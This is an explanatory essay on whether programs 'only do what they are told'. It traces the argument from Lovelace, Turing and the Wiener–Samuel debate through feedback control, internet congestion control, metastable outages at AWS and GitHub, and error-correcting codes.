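# Feedback and self-correction in software: do programs only do what they are told?

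## What does it mean to say that a program only does what it is told?

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out one after another. Programmers often say that a program only does what it is told. They say it to beginners baffled by their own code, and to people who wonder whether a computer might act on its own. Some conclude that software cannot notice or correct its own errors, because that would require it to do something it was not told to do.

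Yet engineers write software that measures the result of its last step, compares that result with a standard and changes the next step accordingly. Whether this contradicts the saying depends on which of at least four claims the speaker has in mind:

- The execution claim: every step a program takes follows from its code, its inputs and its stored state.
- The foresight claim: the author of a program knows in advance what it will do.
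- The intention claim: a program does what its author meant.
- The no-correction claim: a program cannot notice or correct its own errors.

The execution claim is very nearly true of every computer. The other three claims do not follow from it, but people readily infer them from it, and some distinguished people have done so in print.

### Instructions, inputs and stored state

An instruction specifies one small operation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing divided a digital computer into a store that holds information, an executive unit that performs the operations, and a control that takes the instructions in order. One of his sample instructions adds the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302 and puts the result back in 4302. An input is anything that reaches the program from outside, such as a key press,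 a file or a temperature reading. Stored state is whatever the machine holds from earlier steps, such as a running total.

Another of Turing's sample instructions shows why the same code can behave differently on different occasions. If position 4505 contains 0, the control goes next to the instruction in position 6707; otherwise it carries straight on. Two runs of the same instructions can therefore take different paths if 4505 contains 0 in one run and another number in the other.

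He also gave a household example. A mother wants her son Tommy to check every day before school whether the cobbler has finished her shoes. She can ask him each day, or she can put up one notice in the hall that tells him to check, and to destroy the notice when he comes back with the shoes. The words on the notice are the instructions, the state of the cobbler's work is an input, and the presence of the notice is stored state. Tommy follows the same instructions every morning, but on the day the shoes are ready, he brings them home and destroys the notice, which he has never done before.

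Turing considered machines that jump from one definite state to another. His example was a wheel with three positions that clicks round once a second unless someone stops it with a lever. The wheel's last position and the lever together determine its next position, so a small table describes everything it can do. In general, if a machine is in state s and receives input x, its next state is F(s, x), where the machine's code and construction determine F. This rule also covers the earlier examples, and the execution claim is the same rule in words. Even a program that throws electronic dice fits it, if the throw counts as an input.

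The "very nearly" above is there because hardware breaks. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine works properly but its output is false. For example, a computer with no fault in its wiring could type out "0 = 1" all day. Of the two, only errors of functioning are exceptions to the execution claim, and most of what programmers call bugs are errors of conclusion.

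A system's reference is the value, rule or standard it compares its observations against, and the error signal is the measured difference between the two. Feedback is the use of an action's measured result to choose the next action. In negative feedback, the corrective kind, the system uses the error signal to reduce the error. Engineers call a system that measures its results and responds to them a closed loop, and one that acts without measuring its results an open loop. In self-correction, a system detects an error in its own state, output or code and acts to remove it.

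Tommy's errand is a simple closed loop. The reference, or goal, is to have the shoes at home, the error is that they aren't there, and the action that eventually corrects it is Tommy's daily call at the cobbler's. He does all this by following a notice whose wording doesn't change.

### From Lovelace to Turing

People usually trace the saying to a remark about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. In *Notes by the Translator*, published in 1843 with her translation of an article on the engine, Ada Lovelace wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

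Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine does not contain the word "only". Turing added it when he quoted her and later restated the remark as the objection that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. Lovelace did set a limit on discovery in her next sentences, where she said that the engine can follow analysis but cannot anticipate mathematical relations or truths. She was trying to prevent exaggerated ideas about the engine, and in the same passage she warned against the opposite mistake of undervaluing something once the first excitement has worn off.

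Lovelace's notes are more careful about intention and foresight than the saying that descends from them. The Analytical Engine was to take its instructions from punched cards of the kind that controlled Jacquard's looms. She acknowledged the objection that people still have to work out the cards and may make mistakes, and agreed that even if the mechanism itself never errs, "the cards may give it wrong orders". She therefore accepted the execution claim, that the engine carries out its instructions, but not the intention claim, that it does what people intend.

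Lovelace thought much of the engine's value lay in (producing) results that its operator had not foreseen. The operator needed to know only the series of operations, even if nobody had ever worked the formula out. Her example was the motion of the moon. Astronomers had published about 295 coefficients describing the disturbances in its path, and when she compared their results, 14 of the coefficients differed in sign and only 101 agreed exactly in both sign and amount. Mistakes in the algebra were the most common source of such discrepancies, and she wrote that the engine would remove them entirely.

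Her best-known worked example, a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers (a sequence of fractions used in many areas of mathematics), also contains a choice of the kind Turing would later describe. If operation 7 produces zero, a Bernoulli number is complete, and the engine stores it and either stops or begins the next one. Otherwise the result is greater than zero and the computation continues. The same set of cards covers both cases, and the result of operation 7 determines which one the engine follows.

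In 1949 the British physicist Douglas Hartree read Lovelace's remark narrowly. He wrote that it did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", or in which one could set up a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning, but that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem to have this property. Turing, who quotes the passage, agreed with Hartree and went further. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine, meaning that with enough storage and speed and a suitable program it could imitate any other machine that works step by step. If some such machine can learn, then in a sense Babbage's engine could have learned too. Turing thought that this argument probably did not occur to Lovelace or Babbage, and that they had no obligation to claim everything they could have.

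Turing then responded to a stronger-sounding variant, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He explained that he either did not calculate enough to know what to expect or calculated in a hurry. For example, he might assume that two voltages were the same and forget the assumption by the time the experiment was over.

According to Turing, people who think that machines cannot surprise anyone wrongly assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it has the fact. He grants that the assumption is often useful, but it leads people to suppose that there is no merit in merely working out consequences, which is the job computers are built for. His own figures show how large that job can get. The table for the three-position wheel fits on an envelope. The Manchester computer of 1950 had about 2^165,000 possible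 states, a number some 50,000 digits long. Each state followed from the last as strictly as the wheel's did, but no one was ever going to write out the table.

Sylvie Delacroix, in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, objects that Turing's reply to Lovelace replaced her point about originating with a different one about surprise. People constantly fail to anticipate things, and most of those failures have nothing to do with originality. Her example is move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. No expert had anticipated the move's value, and it made experts reconsider their understanding of the game. Delacroix still doesn't call it original, because it was one of many moves that the rules allowed, and finding it took no capacity to reinterpret what the game expects of a player. Darren Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, holds that Turing's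 writing about learning machines makes his reply to Lovelace easier to understand.

Delacroix seems right that surprise is poor evidence of originality. But the claim that matters here is that the programmer foresaw the output, and surprise is good evidence against that. A programmer who is surprised by the output did not know in advance what the program would do, whether the surprise was profound or came from a mistake about voltages.

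Turing also touched on the no-correction claim, in a passage that people quote much less often. He wrote that a machine can help make up its own programs, and that by observing the results of its own behaviour it can modify them to achieve some purpose more effectively. He called these possibilities of the near future. He saw no conflict with the execution claim, because the rules that change when a machine learns are of a lesser kind than the fixed rules that describe how it operates.

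### Wiener against Samuel

Ten years later, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued about the same subject in the journal *Science*. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel, of IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers well enough to beat him.

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that machines can and do transcend some of their designers' limitations, and that in doing so they may be both effective and dangerous. He rejected both the view, which he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and the conclusion people drew from it, that a machine must always remain subject to its makers because they can step in at any time and change its course.

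Wiener's evidence was programs that play checkers. The simplest game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained, pieces lost and mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program stops from time to time to review the record of past games, works out which weights would have best distinguished the games won from the games lost, and uses those weights when it resumes play. After 10 to 20 hours of this, according to Wiener, checkers programs could become markedly better than the person who programmed them. He said their tactics might be quite unforeseen, and he considered even the detailed weighting of their strategy original.

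Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build, but he argued that they may understand it too late. A car can hit a wall before the driver has processed the information from their senses, and a machine that works much faster than its operators may finish a task long before they understand how it did so. He pointed out that human control is itself a feedback process, and that it fails without timely information even when the operator still has the power to act. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they no longer sense the position of their body.

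Samuel replied in September of the same year. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. He says that, barring the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a machine seems to show are either those its programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel says that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

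The clause about subsidiary intentions gives this reply its force. Samuel knew that he had not picked the weights his program ended up with, but he had picked the procedure that picked them, and on his account that is enough. According to *Will the computer outwit man?*, a profile of the field in *Fortune* by Gilbert Burck (1964), Samuel expected programs that would modify their own rules, programs that would modify the way they modify their rules, and machines that would design more powerful machines. None of this troubled him, because no machine would do any of it until a person had shown it how. His checkers program beat him by memory, accuracy and speed, using nothing unknown or unknowable to people. In seconds it did a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years.

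So Wiener's best example does not refute Samuel, and neither would a longer list of clever programs. Samuel admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of its makers. He thought that building a reasonable copy of the brain's connections was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Wiener and Samuel hardly disagree about whether a program follows its instructions. Wiener never suggested that a checkers program had broken one of its rules. He objected to people inferring that a machine is under control because it breaks no rules. Tracing each move back to the programmer's rules does not help an operator who needs to know now whether to switch the machine off. Samuel's insistence that a machine's instructor needs a higher order of understanding than the machine is also hard to reconcile with Turing's earlier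 remark that the teacher of a learning machine will often be very largely ignorant of what is going on inside it.

The weakest point in Samuel's reply is the word "intentions". A consequence can follow from the rules a programmer specified without the programmer having intended it, even in a subsidiary way. Samuel's reply repeats the fallacy Turing identified, but about intention instead of knowledge. People don't intend everything that follows from what they intend, just as they don't know everything that follows from what they know. By Samuel's formula, every bug would count as something the programmer indirectly intended.

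His closing choice between magic and mechanical man is less relevant. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, took the second option without embarrassment, arguing in Burck's article that people are no more and no less determinate than computers. Whether they were right doesn't affect whether software can correct an error.

Samuel did not change his mind about Wiener. His *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, from a 1981 file, describes Wiener's later concern with automation as an almost paranoid obsession and his fears as "largely unjustified". This is a judgment on how computers had turned out by then, and it does not address whose intentions a program carries out.

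### A program that deletes its author's files

Half a century after the exchange in *Science*, much the same argument took place on the internet. On 12 January 2011, *why training a.i. isn't like training your pets*, a post on the blog World of Weird Things, disputed a warning about what an advanced AI might decide to do. XiXi shared the post in *Link* on LessWrong, a discussion site with a strong interest in that question, and the blogger joined the discussion in the comments.

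When someone there remarked that neural networks often do not do what they are told, the blogger answered that they do exactly that. The blogger said that computers contain no magic, only circuits performing the functions people designed them for, and that when a computer does something weird, the cause is a bug. Another commenter asked how it helps to know that a machine does as it is told if its programmer cannot be certain what the instructions amount to. The blogger wondered why anyone would build a program without knowing what they wanted from it. But the commenter meant that programmers can know what they want and still write instructions that do something else. A programmer may write a stupid bug that deletes the contents of the hard drive, and the program will have done exactly what its author told it to do. At this point the blogger agreed that this kind of obedience is not reassuring.

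To show how easy it is to give a machine limits, the blogger had also offered a Java function meant to add two whole numbers unless both are even. The code instead adds them only if both are odd. Given 4 and 6, it returns −1 in place of a sum, as its author wanted, but it also returns −1 for 2 and 3, where the author wanted 5. Even with the condition corrected, 2 and −3 would add up to −1, and a reader of the output couldn't tell that sum from the −1 that means the numbers were not added. The execution claim holds fully for this function, but the intention claim fails.

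A slightly longer program, in the spirit of the commenter's deleted files, can separate all four claims. Suppose that someone wants a nightly clean-up of a folder of scratch files, and writes this:

1. Read the folder's name from the settings file and add a slash to the end of it.
2. List every file under that location that nobody has opened for 90 days.
3. Delete every file on the list.

The program works for months, until one night the settings file is empty. Because the name is blank, only the slash is left after step 1, and on many systems that means the top of the disk, with everything else beneath it. By morning the program has deleted the author's old thesis and several years of photographs.

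The execution claim is true of that night, because the code, the blank name and the files on the disk allowed no other outcome. The foresight claim is false because the author had never considered what a blank name would do, and the intention claim is plainly false too. The no-correction claim is true of this particular program, which runs in open loop, deleting files without any later check on what it deleted.

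But the author, once bitten, can replace step 3 with these:

3. Move every file on the list into a holding folder, and note where each one came from.
4. Count the files that came from outside the scratch folder. (This line of code contains the folder's name outright and does not read it from the settings.)
5. If the count is above zero, put those files back and send the author a message.
6. Empty the holding folder.

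If the settings file goes blank again, the program moves the thesis into the holding folder, gets a count of several thousand, and returns the thesis to its place before anyone is awake. The program has detected and removed an error in its own output, so the no-correction claim is also false, but the execution claim is as true as it was before.

The author did tell the program to check, as a defender of the saying will point out, but this supports only the execution claim, not the other three. The author could write step 4 without foreseeing the blank settings file, and the same check would catch a mistyped folder name or some other mishap that nobody has thought of yet. Fixed instructions can deal with unforeseen errors without listing their causes, so long as they specify how to recognise a bad result.

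The program corrects its output but not its code, so the fault in step 1 remains. If the settings stay blank, the files will make the same round trip every night. And if the author types the wrong folder name into step 4, the program will just as reliably put back the wrong files and delete the rest. Wiener illustrated this kind of trouble with old tales in which magic carries out instructions literally.

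For any program that supposedly corrects itself, it makes sense to ask what the reference is, how the program measures the error, and what acts on the error. In the second clean-up program, the reference is zero files from outside the scratch folder, the count in step 4 measures the error, and step 5 acts on it. The Java function has no reference for its own output, so it will return −1 for 2 plus 3 however often anyone runs it.

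## Can a program contain a negative feedback loop?

Yes. The program that counts misplaced files and puts them back contains a short, simple negative feedback loop. Engineers built such loops out of valves, springs and motors long before anyone could write one in software. In 1943, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argued that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback.

The mathematician was Wiener, Samuel's later opponent. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Wiener's war work with Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it got Wiener thinking about systems that act to close the gap between how things are and how they should be.

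*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition. It argues that not every machine meets this definition. People build clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands do not move towards any particular final position. A torpedo that steers towards its target does meet the definition, and it uses negative feedback, because its distance from the target guides what it does next. In positive feedback, as in certain amplifiers, some of a machine's output is added to its input and corrects nothing.

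"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which doesn't quite fit one of its own examples. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees during the strike to alter the movement. Presumably the snake gets its signals from the frog beforehand, and the strike itself runs in open loop.

A heater on a timer is like the snake in mid-strike. It comes on at six and goes off at eight whatever the room is like. A thermostat takes four lines:

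1. Read the temperature.
2. If it is below 19 degrees, switch the heater on.
3. If it is above 21 degrees, switch the heater off.
4. Wait a minute and go back to line 1.

Both heaters follow fixed instructions, so the execution claim is true of both. If someone leaves a window open, the timer runs the heater for the same two hours and the room stays cold. The thermostat runs the heater longer, although none of its four lines mentions windows.

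### The simplest controller

The thermostat can only switch its heater fully on or fully off. Many programs can make a correction of any size, and then the size matters a great deal. Suppose that a program can raise or lower some quantity directly. Call its value at step k x(k), and call the reference r. The simplest sensible rule is to move by some fraction or multiple of the error:

x(k+1) = x(k) + K(r − x(k))

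K is the gain, meaning how strongly the controller responds to a given error. To see what the rule does to the error, write e(k) for r − x(k) and subtract both sides of the rule from r:

e(k+1) = e(k) − K e(k) = (1 − K) e(k)

So each step multiplies the error by 1 − K. The error shrinks whenever that multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which means whenever K lies between 0 and 2. Here are three gains, each starting from an error of 8:

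| Gain K | Multiplier | Successive errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Settles from one side |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | Overshoots every time, but settles |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | Overshoots by more every time |

With K = 2.5, every correction goes towards the reference but overshoots it, leaving a larger error on the other side, which then produces a larger correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same problem in a machine that overshoots when steering towards a moving light, and compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. These patients show no obvious symptoms at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

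The range from 0 to 2 assumes that nothing else affects the quantity. Suppose the room also loses d degrees at every step. The error then follows e(k+1) = (1 − K) e(k) + d and settles where e = (1 − K) e + d, which gives e = d/K. With K = 0.5 and a loss of 1 degree per step, the room stays 2 degrees too cold for as long as the loss continues, because each correction exactly offsets the loss. Raising K shrinks the remaining error but can't remove it, because K has to stay below 2.

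Integral control removes this remaining error by keeping a running total of past errors and adding a fraction of that total to each correction. The total keeps changing as long as any error remains, so the system can settle only when the error is zero. For the room stuck at 2 degrees too cold, with K still at 0.5, adding a tenth of the running total to each correction brings the error below 0.1 in nine steps. The total settles near 10, and a tenth of that is the 1 degree per step that the room is losing, a figure the programmer never supplied. The fraction has limits too, and in this example it has to stay below K or the swings grow.

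Old measurements do more damage. If the controller acts on a reading that is one step out of date, the error follows e(k+1) = e(k) − K e(k−1). Substituting e(k) = z^k gives z² − z + K = 0. The two roots multiply to K, so once K reaches 1 they can't both be smaller than 1 in size, and the error no longer dies away. The delay shrinks the safe range from K below 2 to K below 1. A gain of exactly 1, which removes the whole error in a single step when the reading is fresh, now produces 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8, repeating indefinitely. A gain of 1.5, which settles when the reading is fresh, now produces growing oscillations of 8, 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29.

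### How the internet slows itself down

In October 1986, the connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traces this and a series of similar collapses to the software that sent the data, and describes what Jacobson and Mike Karels did about them.

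A computer sends data over the internet in packets, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. If an acknowledgement does not arrive in time, the sender assumes the packet was lost and sends it again. The software of the day waited about twice the average round-trip time. Jacobson calculated that this rule worked only up to 30% of the network's capacity. Above that, senders began to repeat packets that were merely late. The duplicates lengthened the queues, which made more packets late. He called this the network equivalent of "pouring gasoline on a fire", and in a footnote he defined congestion collapse as an instability due to positive feedback.

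Part of the repair was a better estimate of how long to wait. If A is the current estimate of the round-trip time and M is the newest measurement, the program replaces A with A + g(M − A). This is the simplest controller again, with the measurement as the reference and g as the gain. Jacobson placed the rule in a family of stochastic gradient algorithms, which is closely related to gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. Because measurements are noisy, a large g makes the estimate jump about, while a small g makes it slow to change. Jacobson preferred smaller values, between 0.1 and 0.2. The new software also tracked how far measurements typically were from the estimate, and waited longer when the difference was large. After that it almost never resent a packet that was only late.

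If the timer is reliable, a missing acknowledgement is useful evidence that a packet was lost. On most paths, fewer than 1% of packets are lost to damage, so a loss probably means that a queue along the path was full. Jacobson's senders therefore treat a loss as a sign of congestion. Each sender has a window, a limit on how much data it may have in transit at once. When a packet times out, the sender halves the window. While acknowledgements keep arriving, it enlarges the window by one packet per round trip. Jacobson said these adjustments took three lines of code.

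A sender has to cut its rate drastically because the queues in a congested network grow exponentially, and senders must back off at least as fast. It has to raise its rate gently because a network is easy to fill and hard to drain, and raising the rate by a percentage each time would soon overshoot. Jacobson had a decent argument for halving, but he wrote that adding a whole packet was "almost certainly too large".

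He tested the change on four simultaneous transfers of a megabyte each, sharing one slow link. Without congestion avoidance, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were retransmissions. One transfer got 8 kilobytes per second and another got half a kilobyte. Resent packets that had already arrived took up about a quarter of the link's capacity. With the new rules, 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the four transfers together used the whole link after about 20 seconds of shrinking oscillation, much like the middle row of the table.

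The rules also tend to even out the shares. Two flows run at 10 and 50 units on a link that can carry 80. Each grows by 10, to 20 and 60, which fills the link, so both halve to 10 and 30. Each then grows by 20, to 30 and 50, and they halve to 15 and 25. Adding the same amount to both flows doesn't change the gap between them, but halving both halves the gap, so it goes from 40 to 20 to 10. If the flows had grown by the same percentage instead, the second would have stayed five times as large as the first.

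That arithmetic assumes that both flows grow at the same rate and lose packets at the same moment, which real flows often don't. In Jacobson's own test, two transfers ran at 8 kilobytes per second and the other two at 4.5, because some receivers ran older software that delayed its acknowledgements. He thought senders alone could not ensure fairness and wanted routers to help. Still, the senders found the link's capacity and stayed close to it without being given the figure.

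### Software that adjusts itself

Van Roy (2006), in *Self Management and the Future of Software Design*, describes the internet's sending software as two nested loops. The inner loop delivers packets reliably, and the outer one monitors the throughput and changes how the inner one behaves. He wanted programmers to build large systems this way on purpose. His basic loop has one part that monitors, one that calculates a correction and one that applies it.

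Around the same time, IBM was promoting what it called autonomic computing, in which people would set the policy for a computer system and software would manage it day to day. IBM's version of the loop has four stages: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Researchers use the term self-adaptive software for programs that run such a loop on themselves or on other programs.

*Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties* (Cámara, Weyns and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an auction website with several web servers and a database. The site must keep its average response time under a limit. Within that limit, it should show as many optional extras, such as recommendations, as possible, and after that it should use as few servers as possible. When a crowd of visitors slows the site, the monitoring stage measures the response time and the analysis stage finds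 that it is above the limit. The planning stage can then choose to start another server, which takes a while, or turn down a "dimmer" that sets the share of pages with recommendations. The last stage carries out the plan, and the cycle starts again with a new measurement.

A programmer can use control theory to work out some properties of such a program before running it. Cámara and colleagues define stability to mean that if the output starts close enough to its target, it stays within a chosen band around the target, though it may never reach the target exactly. Settling time is how long the output takes to enter the band for good. For the simplest controller with a gain of 0.5, one can calculate by hand that an error of 8 drops below 1 at the fourth correction and stays there.

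Such guarantees depend on the accuracy of the model behind them. The stable range from 0 to 2 assumed that one unit of correction moves the quantity by one unit. If it moves the quantity by three, the error multiplier becomes 1 − 3K, and K has to stay below two-thirds. A gain of 1, which would remove the error in one step under the original assumption, would instead double the error and flip its sign at every step. A heating engineer can calculate the effect of a correction from physics. Cámara and colleagues name the lack of precise models as one of the main difficulties in applying control theory to software, though engineers can sometimes fit a model to measurements of a running system. Van Roy points out that software is highly nonlinear, since changing a single bit can have major effects. He suggests designing for a weaker property, that the output always moves in the same direction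 as the input. This is often enough to determine the direction of a correction, but a controller also needs the right size.

Many useful feedback loops in industry need very little theory. After two global outages in late 2025, the internet company Cloudflare changed how it distributes new settings to its machines. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, most changes now go out gradually while software monitors the network's health and automatically reverses a change if the measurements get worse. The engineers who wrote the rollback did not have to foresee what would be wrong with a particular settings file.

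### Loops that make matters worse

Van Roy retells an example of Wiener's in which two feedback loops, each stable on its own, become unstable together. A man feels cold in an air-conditioned hotel lobby and lights a fire. The fire warms the thermostat, so the air conditioning works harder and the lobby gets colder. He stokes the fire, and the lobby gets colder still. In Van Roy's solution, the man leaves the fire alone and adjusts the thermostat.

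*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar pattern in large computer systems, where a brief shock starts an outage that then sustains itself after the shock is over. This can happen without a hardware failure or a software bug in the ordinary sense. The root cause is often a feature added to make the system more efficient or reliable.

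*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of how efficiency creates the danger. A database can answer 300 requests per second. Its operators add a cache, a store of recent answers that handles 90% of requests, so the site can serve 3,000 per second. If the cache fails at full load, all 3,000 requests per second go to a database that can answer only 300.

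They searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 such failures at 11 organisations, counting one case from inside Twitter. These included at least 4 of 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures they found in public reports. Companies tend to publish reports about their worst outages, and the reports often left out details, so the researchers had to use judgment to decide what counted. The figures are better evidence that the pattern recurs in severe outages than of how common it is overall.

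The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) recommended the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and other fields already knew about such problems. Jacobson's footnote about positive feedback, written 33 years earlier, supports him.

Sending a request again usually corrects the problem when the request or its answer has gone missing. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a small model of how resending can go wrong. In the model, a server can handle 35 requests per step, clients send 30, and a program resends every unanswered request every four steps. The backlog drains after a small surge in demand, but after a longer one it grows without limit, even though the clients have gone back to sending 30.

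If P requests are waiting and each is resent every four steps, the repeats add P/4 requests per step. The server can handle only 5 requests per step beyond its normal load, so once more than 20 requests are being resent, the repeats exceed its spare capacity. The queue then grows, and more requests wait long enough to be resent. The server also wastes capacity because many of the repeats in the queue are for requests it has already answered.

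Each half of the model corrects its own errors. The server always works through its queue, and the repeating program strikes off every request that gets an answer. Farahbakhsh and colleagues formalize this by giving each component a number that measures its distance from a good state. The component's own actions never increase that number. For the server, it is the number of queued requests beyond the 35 it can handle. They define a metastable fault as a ring of components in which each can increase the next one's distance, or fail to reduce it when it should be falling. They prove that a metastable failure in their model requires such a ring. The ring doesn't guarantee failure, which also depends on the order of events.

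This is why their remedies change the timing rather than the components. In their model, the storm stops if the repeating program waits longer after each failed try, or if the server puts new requests ahead of repeats. The standard emergency measure is to turn customers away until the backlog clears. In September 2026, engineers at Uber described a system called error ownership, which they built to prevent and contain retry storms.

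Farahbakhsh and colleagues also analyse an incident at a gaming company where a cluster manager, a program that keeps a set number of servers active, began switching them on and off endlessly. Each active server was supposed to send the manager a regular signal. If the signal stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke another. When some servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they missed their signals, and the manager put them to sleep too. Sleep took effect at once but waking took time, so even fewer servers were left to carry the load. The replacements woke up into the same overload, and the cycle continued after the crashed servers had recovered.

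Here too the controller acted on outdated information. The manager treated a busy server as a dead one, and it made its next decision before the servers it was waking were ready. In the redesigned manager, the sleep command waits until every pending wake-up has had time to finish. This works even if the designer never finds out why the busy servers stopped responding. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, instead use models and simulators that let engineers predict when a service is vulnerable.

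### What Amazon's automation failed to repair

On the night of 19 October 2025, a large part of AWS in northern Virginia stopped working properly, and the last services recovered the next afternoon or later. The best account, AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, describes several corrective systems going wrong one after another, for different reasons.

DynamoDB is a database service that many of Amazon's other services depend on. Computers find its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. DynamoDB has so many machines behind it that software keeps the directory entries up to date. One program, the Planner, monitors the machines and periodically writes a new plan for which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently carry out the plans. Amazon used three so that the work would continue if one failed.

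Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. That night, one Enactor made this check and then ran into unusually long delays. During those delays, the Planner produced many newer plans and another Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, because its check, though correct when made, was long out of date. Meanwhile, the faster Enactor had started its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the plan that had just gone into force, which removed every address for the service in that region.

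The entry for one of the company's most important addresses was now empty, an obvious error that AWS says "the automation failed to repair". With the active plan gone, the system was in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. The check AWS describes compared the ages of two plans, and AWS mentions no rule requiring the live entry to contain at least one address. Engineers found the cause within an hour and had restored the addresses by hand by 2:25 a.m.

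Another loop then failed in a more familiar way. The system that starts new virtual machines keeps a lease on each physical server, a temporary claim that it has to renew. Renewals depended on DynamoDB, so the leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them all at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", nearly the same term Jacobson used in 1988. The engineers had no established procedure for it. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines to empty the queues, and by 5:28 they had restored the leases.

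Health checks caused the next problem. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, have a subsystem that tests each machine and takes it out of service if it fails. New machines were going into service before their network settings had reached them, so healthy machines alternated between failing and passing the test, and the software kept removing and restoring them. This switching slowed the health checks, and the delays set off an automatic response that removed even more capacity. At 9:36 engineers turned the automatic response off, and the connection errors stopped.

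Amazon's planned repairs mostly put limits on its feedback loops. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to cap how much capacity a load balancer may remove after failed health checks, and to admit work to the overloaded systems based on queue length. The cap works like a lower gain because it limits how much a controller can change in response to bad information.

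### "It only compares because someone told it to"

As with the clean-up program, a defender of the saying can correctly object that a thermostat merely follows an instruction to compare two numbers. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that a system with negative feedback can be as deterministic as one without it, and that what they called purpose does not require a cause that comes after its effect. Every example so far, including the outages, is consistent with the execution claim.

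The claim that programs cannot correct themselves fails, because their instructions don't have to list what might go wrong. Under Jacobson's congestion control scheme, senders halve their windows whether the congestion comes from a new conversation, a slow link or a cause that did not exist when the scheme was published in 1988. In a simple heating controller that keeps a running total of the temperature error, the total even comes to reflect the size of a heat loss that no one had measured.

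But the cause does have to affect what the program measures. GitHub, a company that stores software projects, had an outage of almost eight hours on 17 August 2026. Hochstein (2026) quotes and discusses the company's public account in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*. The account attributes the outage to a new peak in traffic and an autoscaler, a loop that is supposed to add capacity when demand rises. A sidecar, a helper program that runs beside a service and handles its network connections, ran out of capacity. The autoscaler's policy was based on the main service and not on the sidecar's limits, so it did not add capacity when the sidecar needed it. The failure spread until four of the machines that direct GitHub's traffic had reached their own limits.

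## How can fixed instructions correct corrupted data or a wrong state?

GitHub's autoscaler measured the wrong thing, but a program that reads a number back from memory often has nothing to check it against. If the program stored a 10 and the memory now holds an 11, it can't tell that the number has changed. The usual solution is to store extra data that must agree with the number. A fixed rule can then detect a disagreement and often correct it.

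### Redundancy and distance

Computers store data as bits, each a 0 or a 1. Electrical interference, a cosmic ray or a damaged memory cell can flip a bit. The simplest protection is a single extra bit, called a parity bit, which is set to make the total number of 1s even. The data 1011 contains three 1s, so its parity bit is 1 and the memory stores 10111. If one bit flips, the number of 1s becomes odd, which shows that there is an error but not which bit flipped. If two bits flip, the number of 1s is even again, so the parity check doesn't detect the error.

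Storing every bit three times is better. A 1 becomes 111, and a program that reads 101 can take the majority value, 1. But this takes two extra bits for every bit of data.

The Hamming distance between two strings of the same length is the number of positions in which they differ. An error-correcting code permits only certain strings, called codewords, and the number of flipped bits it can detect or correct depends on the distance between the closest two. With a single parity bit, the closest codewords are at distance 2, so one flip can't turn one codeword into another, but it can leave a string that is equally close to several of them. With tripled bits, the codewords 000 and 111 are at distance 3. After one flip, the string is at distance 1 from the original codeword and 2 from the other, so choosing the nearest codeword corrects the error, though after two flips it gives the wrong codeword.

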